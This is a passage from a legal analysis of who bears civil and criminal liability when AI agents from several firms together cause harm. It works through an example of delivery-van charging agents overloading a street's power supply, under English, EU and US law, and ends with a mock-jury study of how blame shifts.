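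Y would not be vicariously liable if its AI agent overlooked the same warning. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement of July 2026 concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. Mandagere explains that the doctrine makes one person liable for another's tort (a civil wrong such as negligence), and an AI system is not a person. The owner of the medicines would have to prove that Y itself, or a human being for whom Y was responsible, had been careless. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* points out that an employer remains liable in the usual way if an employee acts wrongfully while using AI.

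Suppose human schedulers carelessly cause one accident in every 1,000 jobs, and an AI agent making the same mistake causes one in every 10,000. Over 100,000 jobs, the humans cause 100 accidents and their employer pays for all of them. The agent causes ten, but a firm that took reasonable care in choosing, testing and supervising it pays for none. Automation prevents 90 accidents, but the ten remaining victims get no compensation from the firm. The firm would save money on claims even if its agent were no safer than the humans, and that is harder to defend.

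The usual reasons for holding employers vicariously liable for their employees also apply to firms that run AI agents. In a 2012 case about abuse at a Catholic school, the UK Supreme Court mentioned that an employer can insure against the loss, creates the risk by giving someone the work, and has some control over how that person does it. All of this is true of a firm that runs an AI agent. Parliament could make businesses liable for their AI systems as they are for their employees, but it would have to define what counts as a mistake by software, since courts normally judge carelessness by what a reasonable person would have done.

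Non-delegable duties, which a person cannot discharge merely by giving the job to someone competent, already close part of the gap. Examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce considers that a party with such a duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm the party had to prevent, even if the party was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. An NHS trust therefore could not escape liability for a faulty diagnostic tool by blaming the developer. Mills & Reeve add that the trust could seek a contribution from the party at fault.

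It is unclear whether this principle covers harm caused by AI tools. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by contractors. The Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a non-delegable duty. Among other things, it required that the contractor had been negligent, and an AI tool cannot itself be negligent. A court could extend the principle to defective tools, as the taskforce expects, or it could require that a human somewhere in the chain was careless.

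*Woodland* also required an existing relationship that placed the victim in the defendant's care. A patient has such a relationship with a hospital, so a non-delegable duty could help the patient if the hospital's agent accepted a wrong dose from a supplier's agent. The owner of the medicines had no relationship with the user or with X, Y or Z, and would probably have to prove negligence.

### Treating the agent as a tool

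Criminal law has an older way to hold a person responsible for a crime committed through an innocent agent. In *Saunders and Archer* (1573), Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate a little and handed the rest to their daughter, who died. The wife was an innocent agent because she knew nothing about the poison, so Saunders was guilty as the principal in the girl's murder. Archer had advised Saunders to poison his wife, but he was not an accessory to the daughter's murder, because her death was not the crime he had helped to plan.

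The chain between the defendant and the death can be longer. In *Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse did not use it and left it on the mantelpiece, where her own small child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder although the poison did not reach the baby as she had planned. By the same reasoning, a user who meant to kill someone could be guilty of murder even if the fatal instruction passed through AI agents the user had never heard of.

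Krook applies the innocent-agent rule mainly to the people an AI agent hires, but some scholars apply it to the AI system itself. Coco objects that an innocent agent has to be a person, and that an AI system is an instrument. Someone who uses one to commit a crime is therefore the direct perpetrator, just as if he had pulled a trigger. Coco admits that the distinction makes little practical difference, because the user is a principal either way.

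Either theory applies only if the user had the mental element for the crime. That element is clearly present in one of Coco's examples, in which a cyberwarfare specialist corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it will mistake hospitals for military targets. A harder case is a general who deploys an autonomous weapon after learning that it has mistaken civilians for combatants. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians, but the ICC normally requires intention and knowledge. The user who asked X's agent to charge forty vans cheaply had no guilty mind, so calling the agents tools would not make that user a criminal.

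A prosecutor could also try to show that the firm itself had a guilty mind. English courts have traditionally looked for this in a company's senior people, who may know nothing about what one of its AI agents did. Krook favours an Australian approach called "systems intentionality", which treats a company's policies and working practices as evidence of its state of mind. Some judges of Australia's highest court drew on it in *Productivity Partners* (2024), a civil case about a college that removed checks on how it enrolled students. Similarly, if a firm switched off its agent's safety checks to save time, that might be evidence of recklessness. This approach is more promising than looking for intention in the agent, because firms choose their systems and courts can already punish firms.

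### Joint criminal enterprise and weapons developers

The most detailed attempt to apply group liability to the makers of AI concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons* (Winter, 2021) argues that programmers should bear more responsibility as soldiers lose control over individual attacks. Because few programmers want to commit war crimes, Winter turns to a doctrine that can hold them liable even if they did not want the crimes to happen.

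The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed this doctrine, also called joint criminal enterprise. In its extended form, people who share a criminal plan are liable for a further crime by one of them if that crime was a foreseeable result of the plan and they knowingly took the risk. Winter breaks it into five components.

| Component | Where it could hold for developers | Where it could fail |
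|---|---|---|
| A common criminal purpose | Military programmers, and contractors who work closely with the armed forces | Commercial programmers with no link to the users; any plan that is lawful |
| A further crime outside that purpose | A soldier or commander uses the weapon to commit a war crime | Nobody can prove that person's guilt |
| The crime was a natural and foreseeable result | Military programmers who know the plan and the weapon's limits | Programmers who wrote general software without a particular use in mind |
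| The developer was aware of the risk | Work on critical functions, such as recognising targets | Work on navigation, fuel monitoring or communications |
| The developer furthered the purpose | Lawful coding that made a significant contribution | A negligible contribution, or mere silence from a junior programmer |

The first two components in the table are the weakest. Winter accepts that the plan must itself involve a crime, and that a lawful plan that goes wrong is not enough. Yet he suggests that military programmers' common purpose would usually be to prepare to fight an enemy, which can be lawful. A programmer who helped an army plan ethnic cleansing would meet the requirement, but one who wrote bad targeting software for a lawful war would not.

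Joint criminal enterprise also requires a human who committed the further crime. Winter recognises that a developer's liability depends on someone else's guilt. Coco adds that the doctrine cannot make anyone liable if the conduct belongs entirely to a machine, or if nobody had the mental element for the further crime. It therefore fails in the cases that most need a new rule.

Foreseeability is more open to argument. Other scholars have warned that developers could say they couldn't predict what an autonomous weapon would do. Winter replies that such systems may be more predictable than soldiers, and cites AlphaGo, a Go program that won 99.8% of its games against other programs. This is a poor example because a high win rate makes the result of a game predictable but not the moves, and some of AlphaGo's moves astonished expert players. Winter also makes a better argument, that instability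 is itself a foreseeable danger. Programmers who know that their software confuses civilians with soldiers can foresee that it may hit civilians, even if they can't predict which ones.

Prosecutors would have few places to use the doctrine. The ICC's statute does not include it, and the court's judges have avoided it. In 2010 a tribunal in Cambodia questioned whether the doctrine's extended form was part of customary international law. That form also closely resembles the English foresight rule that *Jogee* abolished. The doctrine would not help with the vans either, because recharging them was not a criminal purpose.

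### The case for giving AI agents legal status

These gaps have led some scholars to ask whether AI agents should be defendants themselves. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) describes a program called Random Darknet Shopper, which artists gave $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace. It bought, among other things, some Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program in 2015 and later returned everything except the Ecstasy. The artists were easy to find, but if people around the world had written the program together and it had unexpectedly learned to buy drugs, there might have been nobody to charge.

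Abbott and Sarch call such cases "hard AI crimes". They oppose punishing the AI system, but they build the best argument they can for it. Companies have no bodies or feelings, yet courts convict them, sometimes for harm that nobody can trace to one employee's wrongdoing. Convicting an AI system could express society's condemnation and deter further crimes. Presumably it would deter the people who own or build AI systems, since they would lose something valuable if a court ordered one to be switched off. But Abbott and Sarch fear that punishing AI systems would confuse basic legal concepts, harm innocent people connected with the system and lead to demands for AI rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for humans and perhaps wider civil liability.

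Philosophers have a different argument for treating some collections as agents. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit show that a group's judgement can differ from that of most of its members. Suppose a committee will approve the charging plan only if the cable can carry the load and the street's other demand for power is low.

| Member | Is the cable strong enough? | Is other demand low? | Approve the plan? |
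|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| Lena | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee follows its votes on the two questions, it must approve a plan that two of its three members would reject, but if it follows the vote on the plan, its decision contradicts its answers to those questions. To be consistent, a group therefore needs a way to form views that are not simply those of its members. List and Pettit argue that such a group can be responsible for what it does if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

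In 2021, List extended this argument to AI, tentatively suggesting that some AI systems could one day be responsible agents with limited legal personhood. For dangerous uses, he would allow autonomous systems only if their makers designed them to act as moral agents or someone else took on the liability. His argument might cover a team of AI agents that one firm designed to deliberate and vote. It does not fit the agents that charged the vans, because they had no shared procedure for forming a view about the street's power supply.

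Other proposals do not treat AI agents as people. Krook describes one by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in which the law would impose duties on AI agents and require developers to build agents that obey those duties. Another, by Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, would put all of a user's agents into an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. The A-corp could make contracts and spend money, and a court could fine or bankrupt it.

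The English debate is at an early stage. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* notes that the taskforce does not propose reforms. The Law Commission has raised legal personality for some AI systems as a possible reform but has not recommended it.

### Empty pockets and endless copies

An AI agent owns nothing, so a judgment against it would be worthless unless someone gave it money or insurance. Making it a defendant could leave the victim worse off. Suppose a court blamed the three agents for 60% of the £900,000 loss and the firms for the rest. If each defendant owed only its own share, the owner of the medicines would be unable to recover £540,000.

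In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good the damage they caused, alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. But insurance can pay victims without robots being legal persons, as it does for cars. Many experts in AI and law objected to the proposal, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

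It is also unclear what a court would be punishing. Krook points out that if a court banned one running copy of an agent, the user could start again in a new chat, while banning the underlying model would also punish every copy that had done nothing wrong. Giving each agent an identity number doesn't solve this, because a new copy can get a new number.

Copies make it just as hard to say how large a group is. The Indian rule on unlawful assemblies requires five members, and five copies of one model could count as five members or as one. Suppose Y's agent had made forty copies of itself, one to schedule each van, and deleted them afterwards. If a court divided the £900,000 equally between all the agents that did the work, counting the copies but not the agent that made them, the forty copies would together owe about £857,000 and the agents of X and Z about £21,000 each. If it counted the copies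 as one agent, that agent and the agents of X and Z would each owe £300,000 for the same harm.

An A-corp avoids this problem by treating each owner's collection of agents as one unit, instead of counting the agents individually. In the van example, however, there would be three A-corps, one for each firm. That might help the owner of the medicines find out whom to sue, but so could a register of which firm runs which agent.

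The greatest danger of giving AI agents legal status is that it would protect the firms that make and run them. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use artificial persons to avoid their own liability. People can already do this with companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi hit a pedestrian in New York. The taxi belonged to one of ten companies in which the same man held shares, and each company had two cabs and only the minimum insurance of $10,000. New York's highest court held that the pedestrian's complaint did not justify making the shareholder pay personally. A firm could similarly put £10,000 into an A-corp and let it take risks that might cost strangers £900,000.

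Legislators could prevent this by keeping the firm liable as well, or by requiring the A-corp to hold enough insurance. But if the firm remains fully liable, the victim gains little from being able to sue its agent too. Legal status would be most useful where nobody can identify a person behind the agent, but in those cases the agent probably hasn't been given any money.

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects. Utah passed a similar law in 2024 that also covers plants, bodies of water and the weather. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from serving as company directors. Without a rule of that kind, a ban on AI personhood may leave a loophole, because a company remains a legal person even if its human directors approve whatever an AI agent decides.

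## What does current civil law say when several firms' agents cause one harm?

Nobody can sue the three agents that overloaded the street, so the owner of the spoiled medicines has to claim against the people and firms behind them. His chances depend on the country. In England and the European Union, producers can be liable for defective products even if they took care. This liability covers personal injury but not business stock. Suppose the same power cut also stopped a ventilator in Nora's home on the street and left her with a brain injury.

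### Duty and breach in England

The fullest guide to the English rules is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 Legal Statement on unintended harm caused by AI. It does not bind courts, but Mills & Reeve expect it to influence judges.

According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between firms in an AI supply chain. If Y had promised to pay for scheduling errors, X could hold Y to that promise. Neither firm could use the contract against Nora or the owner of the medicines, who never agreed to it.

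Contracts between the firms can still produce unfair results. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report to Parliament, says that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers. If X, Y and Z had all built their agents on a fourth firm's model and accepted its standard terms, they might have to bear the whole loss between them even if the model partly caused the harm.

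Without a contract, the owner would have to sue in negligence, where recovery depends on the kind of loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly damaged the cable that supplied a factory with electricity. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on metal it would have melted during the rest of the power cut. By the same reasoning, the owner could claim £900,000 for his medicines, while a bakery on the street that lost only a night's production could claim nothing.

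The owner must also show that the firm he is suing owed him a duty of care. The taskforce thinks that the developer of a narrow application may owe one if it should have known that errors were likely, hard for users to detect and harmful. It thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe one if nobody could have foreseen the use that caused the harm. Z's agent has one job, and drawing too much power is an obvious way for it to do damage, so a duty is easier to prove against Z than against the firm that supplied the model.

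On breach, Mandagere explains that a court might examine how the firm tested the system, whether it took reasonable steps to select a model and whether it should have used AI at all. Y looks careless if it tested its agent on five vans but never on a fleet large enough to strain a street's supply. Z looks careless if it let its agent run any number of chargers at full power without checking the total. X looks less careless if it only let its agent use a reputable scheduling service. But a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure very hard to predict, and interactions between agents are a likely source of such failures.

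### Causation in the Legal Statement

The taskforce sees no general difficulty in applying the but-for test to AI. The court would ask whether the medicines would have survived if Y had tested its agent on a large fleet and added a limit. Experts could help answer this by running simulations with and without the limit.

An agent's autonomy would not necessarily break the chain of causation between a firm's carelessness and the harm. The taskforce compares autonomous AI to a child, since courts usually do not treat a child's act, even a deliberate one, as breaking the chain. Y could not escape liability merely because Z's agent chose full power without human approval.

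Missing records are a greater problem. If a defendant's own breach of duty made a fact hard to prove, English courts judge the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships, and the Court of Appeal held this against it in a claim over hearing loss. The taskforce suggests similar treatment for a developer that should have recorded certain inputs but did not. This would help the owner only if the firm had a duty to keep the record. Z's failure to keep a log also would not justify judging Y's evidence more harshly.

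Even with a complete log, nobody may be able to explain why a model produced a particular output. The taskforce suggests that a court might therefore take the approach in *Fairchild*, which lets a claimant succeed by proving that the defendant materially increased a risk. A&O Shearman points out that courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, so Nora would have a better chance of using it than the owner of the medicines.

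This suggestion is in tension with the taskforce's confidence in experiments. The court in *Fairchild* made an exception because the claimants could not prove causation scientifically. A claimant who can rerun the agents and show how often each setting causes an overload may not need that exception, and may not qualify for it.

### When each firm must have been careless

The final Legal Statement also adds a discussion of material contribution. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the Statement's example, in which two waste plants negligently discharge equal amounts of pollution into a river. One plant has only human staff and the other uses an AI system. Together they push the pollution above a threshold.

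Mishcon de Reya sets out strict conditions for the rule. Each party must have broken a duty of care and contributed to a single harm, and no contribution can have been necessary or sufficient by itself. Whether the plants meet these conditions depends on how much waste is involved. Suppose the river can absorb 100 units of waste without harm.

| Plants and discharges | Total | Total without one plant | Does each plant pass the but-for test? | Would one plant have been enough? |
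|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plants, 60 units each | 120 | 60 | Yes | No |
| Two plants, 120 units each | 240 | 120 | No | Yes |
| Three plants, 60 units each | 180 | 120 | No | No |

Two plants that discharge 60 units each are both but-for causes, so the claimant doesn't need a special rule. Two equal discharges can never meet Mishcon de Reya's conditions, although three can. Mills & Reeve describe the rule more broadly, as covering contributions to a harm that would have happened anyway, which would include the two plants that discharge 120 units each. The broader version is better because a polluter should not escape liability by polluting more.

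The requirement of a breach matters more for AI agents. In the example of twenty firms, each firm's agent plugged in two vans, and any fifteen firms could have overloaded the street. Suppose some firms ignored a warning, while the electricity company had assured the rest that charging was safe. If five were careless, the other fifteen would have caused the power cut without them, so the owner could not meet the condition, as Mandagere describes it, that the damage would not have happened but for the wrongdoers' combined acts. If six were careless, the other fourteen would not have been enough, so the rule could apply to all six. So whether five careless firms are liable can depend on whether a sixth firm they have never heard of was also careless.

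Material contribution would not help the owner if X, Y and Z had each taken reasonable care. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. However, A&O Shearman notes that the taskforce also recognises that multi-agent systems can behave unpredictably, and that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for more autonomous systems unless the law develops. Both views are plausible, because greater autonomy leaves fewer people to blame apart from the developer but makes it harder to prove what the developer should have foreseen.

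### Software and the Consumer Protection Act

Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, Nora would not have to prove that anyone was careless. A producer is liable for injury caused by a product that is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. But the Act defines a product as goods or electricity, including components, and the taskforce thinks software supplied on its own is unlikely to qualify. So the Act probably would not cover Y's scheduling agent if Y offered it only as an online service.

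Z might be liable if it made the chargers and sold them with its agent installed, because people can reasonably expect a set of chargers not to black out a street. If the maker of a defective control unit inside the chargers were also liable, it and Z would be jointly and severally liable to Nora. The unit's maker would have a defence if the defect was wholly due to Z's design or instructions.

The owner of the medicines could not use the Act even against Z, because the Act covers damage to property only if that type of property is ordinarily intended for private use and the claimant meant to use it mainly for that purpose.

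The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. It provisionally proposes to treat software and AI systems as products, whether built into a device or downloaded. It also proposes letting courts presume a defect, subject to rebuttal, and share the risk between the parties when proof is exceptionally difficult.

Some of the proposals would add possible defendants, such as online marketplaces, firms that store and dispatch goods, and the British representatives of foreign producers. These additions concern how a product reaches its buyer, so they do not settle the harder question of who produced a combination of agents that formed overnight. The main proposals would also leave the rule on joint and several liability unchanged. Nora would gain a possible claim against Y, but the owner would gain nothing, because the proposed extension to property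 covers only things used both privately and professionally.

Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that the government plans to build on this review by consulting in 2027 on who should be liable for such breaches. Any resulting change in the law could matter if an intruder had tampered with one of the agents.

### Connected agents under the European directive

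The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product. It applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) Under its recitals, software counts as a product even if customers use it through the cloud. A firm that develops software for its own use is also a manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

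Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, the loss of private data or damage to property that they do not use exclusively for professional purposes. Nora could therefore use it against a firm whose agent was defective, but the owner of the medicines could not.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people can rightly expect or than the law requires. A court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning, and the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to connect to it. Y therefore could not defend its agent just by showing that it works well by itself. If Y offers the agent to any charging service on an open network, the court should ask whether the agent's timetables are safe when the chargers run at full power.

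The directive may also make one firm liable for another firm's agent. A component is any item, tangible or not, that is integrated into a product or "inter-connected" with it. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defective component under its control, including one whose connection it authorises or consents to. If Z's agent was a defective component of X's product and under X's control, Nora could sue X as well as Z.

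X would reply that it never chose Z. If X had approved a list of services for its agent and Z was on it, the case for consent would be strong. If X had let its agent search the open internet for help, it could argue that this general permission was not consent to a connection with Z. That argument is awkward because X would face less liability after giving its agent more freedom. A court could avoid this result by treating X's decision to let its agent choose its own partners as consent to the agent's choices, though that would stretch the ordinary meaning of "consent".

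### What Nora would have to prove

Nora must normally prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive reduces this burden. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must be able to order a firm to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If Y refuses, the court presumes that Y's agent was defective. It also presumes a defect if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such an injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury.

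If Nora establishes a defect and her injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, she only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the court will then presume it. The firm can try to rebut these presumptions.

These rules suit a single faulty product better than a chain of agents. Disclosure covers only evidence at a firm's disposal, so a firm that never kept a log has no log to disclose. The directive also does not presume that every agent in a chain was defective. If the evidence shows that one of the three agents must have been defective but not which one, Nora may be unable to show that any particular agent was likely defective.

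A firm such as Y could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge while it controlled the agent. Proving that Y itself failed to notice the defect is not enough. Y also cannot escape liability by showing that the defect came from a later software update, if that update was under its control. This second rule matters for agents because their developers may change the underlying model every few weeks.

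If Y's and Z's agents were both defective and both caused the injury, the firms would be jointly and severally liable to Nora. Y could not reduce what it owed her by proving that someone else's act had contributed too. Y could seek recourse from Z under national law, unless Y had built Z's software into its own product and had waived that right by contract when Z was a small firm.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

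In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Businesses as well as individuals could have used it, so it would have covered the owner of the medicines. It would have let courts order the providers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to disclose evidence, and presume carelessness if they refused.

The proposal would also have let the court presume that Y's carelessness influenced its agent's timetable, if the owner proved that Y had been careless and that the timetable led to the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered this influence excessively difficult to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

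The withdrawal probably made little difference to the owner. Agents that schedule delivery vans may not have counted as high-risk, and he would still have had to prove that Y was careless. The presumption would have helped him if Y had skipped a test and nobody could say whether the test would have changed its agent's behaviour, but it would not have helped him establish which agent's output led to the power cut. He now has to rely on national law, such as section 830 of the German Civil Code, which can make several wrongdoers liable when nobody can tell which of them caused the harm.

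### California's Assembly Bill 316

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the harm. If the vans had been in Los Angeles, Y could not defend itself by saying that nobody at Y had chosen one o'clock.

The law does not itself make anyone liable, so the owner would still have to prove negligence or another ground for his claim. The law also expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Y could therefore argue that no reasonable firm would have foreseen what its agent did. This is close to the forbidden defence, but Y would have to explain what it did to anticipate problems and could not simply point to the agent's independence.

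Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, the law does not specify which company loses the defence. On the law's wording, each company should lose it for any AI system that it developed, modified or used, but it is unclear what counts as use. Y's agent, not an employee of Y, called Z's agent. If that counts as Y using Z's agent, Y cannot blame that agent's autonomy; otherwise, Y can still say that another firm's system caused the harm by itself.

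The owner might do better with a product liability claim in California than in Europe, because American product liability generally covers damage to business property other than the product itself. But he would first have to persuade the court that the agents are products. Mindy Duffourc, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, notes that the same online gambling app was a product in one state but not in another (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026). She adds that tests for defects concern a product's condition, whereas systems with AI components show behaviour. For example, Y's agent might have produced thousands of safe timetables with the same software that produced the harmful one.

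A claimant also faces the problem that the agents came from different makers. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's Supreme Court considered pumps and valves that sailors on a warship had used with other companies' asbestos parts. It held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it took a substantial part in creating a harmful combined use. The makers of the pumps and valves were not liable. Y is in a worse position than those makers because its own timetable was one of the two things that overloaded the street. X, whose agent only passed on a request, has a better chance of escaping liability under this rule.

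### Proposals in Congress

No federal law settles these questions. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers. The bill would settle whether Y's agent is a product, but a court would still have to decide which of the three agents was defective.

The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This fits the owner's case well, since he was a third party and nobody intended the overload. But the draft is about frontier AI, so the most likely defendant would be the firm that supplied the underlying model. That firm may know the least about vans and chargers, and it might also have the most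 money. If the three agents ran on three companies' models, a court would still need to decide which company's model had taken the harmful action.

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties also want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. Liability for users could affect the van example, because the delivery business that asked for cheap charging was also a user.

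### Does existing law cope?

The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch argued in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that existing law can largely handle harm caused by AI agents. The UK taskforce, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, similarly considers the problems of proving causation "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields.

Srinivasan disagrees, at least for agents from several firms, and makes three objections. The rules on component parts depend on somebody having chosen the parts in advance, but an AI agent chooses its partners while it works. An employer's liability for employees requires someone to have authorised the act, but no person authorised the whole chain. The rules on joint wrongdoers could apply in theory, but without a record of what passed between the agents, a victim can hardly show which one caused the harm.

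The objection about components is sound for American law but weaker in Europe, where the directive covers connections as well as built-in parts. The point about employers is correct but not specific to chains of agents. The American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law treated computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so the rules for employers would not straightforwardly apply to a single AI agent either.

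The objection about joint wrongdoers is partly right. When several careless firms cause one indivisible loss and are jointly and severally liable, the victim does not need to know each firm's share. But he must prove that each firm he sues was careless and that its carelessness was a cause of the loss. The outcome of the van example in England therefore depends on the evidence on both points.

| What the court finds | What the owner could recover |
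|---|---|
| Y was careless, and the medicines would have survived if it had taken care | £900,000 from Y |
| Y and Z were both careless, and care by either would have saved the medicines | £900,000 in total, from either or both |
| One of the firms was careless, but no log shows which | Probably nothing, unless a firm had a duty to keep the missing log or a court extends *Fairchild* |
| X, Y and Z all took reasonable care | Nothing |

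Herbosch's view is persuasive when the records show who was careless, but Srinivasan's is stronger when they don't. Two of her proposals address that problem. One would require firms to log every handover between agents, including who built the agent that acted. The other would give each agent a verifiable identity.

Some of the technology already exists. Srinivasan mentions OpenTelemetry, a software project that has published a standard way of tracing agents' actions, and work on agent identity by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In her view, the law still lacks a duty to use such technology. That duty would also help the owner when a log is missing, because English judges could then apply the approach in *Keefe* to the firm that failed to keep it.

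If all three firms had been careful, the owner would have nobody to sue in negligence, even with better records. Srinivasan's remaining proposal might help him, because she asks legislators to decide how to assign liability to firms whose agents combined without human approval. Her options are joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent is primarily responsible. Shares in proportion to fault would give the owner nothing if nobody was at fault. Under the presumption, X might have to pay, but only if legislators also specified that X could not rebut the presumption by proving that it had taken care.

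## How would each joint-liability rule divide the loss, and what would it encourage?

Suppose the owner of the medicines overcomes these obstacles and a court finds X, Y and Z all liable for his £900,000 loss. Y is insolvent and cannot pay anything.

### Dividing £900,000

Say the court puts 50% of the fault on X, 30% on Y and 20% on Z. Under several liability, X owes £450,000 (50% of £900,000) and Z owes £180,000 (20%). The owner receives £630,000 and loses the £270,000 that Y owed.

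Under joint and several liability, he can demand the full £900,000 from either solvent firm. If he chooses Z, Z can claim contribution from X. Without Y, X and Z divide the loss in proportion to their shares of 50% and 20%, so X bears 50/70 (about £642,900) and Z bears 20/70 (about £257,100).

This proportional method is much more common in modern American law than splitting the missing share equally, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026). In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), for example, a California court raised two solvent wrongdoers' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%.

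If the court has no basis for comparing the firms' fault, it may give them equal shares of £300,000 each. X and Z then split Y's share and pay £450,000 each. Z pays about £193,000 more than under the fault percentages, and X pays that much less.

Market-share liability needs different facts, because X, Y and Z's agents did different jobs. It could apply if all three firms sold interchangeable scheduling agents and nobody could tell whose agent wrote the timetable. If X had 60% of the market, Y 25% and Z 15%, X would owe £540,000 and Z £135,000, and the owner would receive £675,000 from them.

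| Rule | Shares of X, Y and Z | Owner receives | X bears | Z bears | Owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 50%, 30%, 20% | £630,000 | £450,000 | £180,000 | £270,000 |
| Joint and several liability, shares by fault | 50%, 30%, 20% | £900,000 | £642,900 | £257,100 | Nothing |
| Joint and several liability, equal shares | One third each | £900,000 | £450,000 | £450,000 | Nothing |
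| Market-share liability | 60%, 25%, 15% | £675,000 | £540,000 | £135,000 | £225,000 |

The rules also need different evidence. Under several liability, the court must set percentages before anyone knows what the owner will receive, while under joint and several liability the owner can leave the firms to argue about percentages among themselves. Equal shares suit cases like that of the two equally careless hunters. A market-share rule needs sales figures and a definition of the market, because a firm that serves a few very large fleets might have 5% of the customers but 40% of the vans.

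As a compromise, some American states provide that a defendant may owe the whole loss only if it has at least 51% of the fault. With X at 50%, the owner would receive £630,000. If one percentage point of fault moved from Z to X, he could recover all £900,000 from X, so a sympathetic jury might be tempted to assign X that extra point.

### How mock jurors moved the blame

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether people do this. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors, each working alone on two of four accidents involving generative AI. In one, criminals used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, and in another, an AI system deleted business data. The participants first divided the fault between the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Finally, the participants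 learned rules about damages, saw on a calculator who would pay what, and divided the fault a third time.

In the first round, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. Three of them gave identical answers about a leaked manuscript, assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. The three reacted differently when they could no longer blame the system.

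| Second answer | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the system's 15% to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved blame from both the system and the deployer | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" for blame that moves from the AI system to the victim or user. Assuming the deployer should inherit all the system's blame, leakage occurred in 71 (73%) of the 97 judgments that had blamed the system. The user's share rose in 48 of those 71, the victim's in 40, and both in 17. But the 71 include judgments by people who only scaled up the shares they had assigned earlier. Measured against proportional scaling, leakage occurred in only 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

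The lower figure is better evidence that people changed their view of the humans involved. But the experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without the instruction about legal persons, so some people may have changed their answers simply because they reconsidered.

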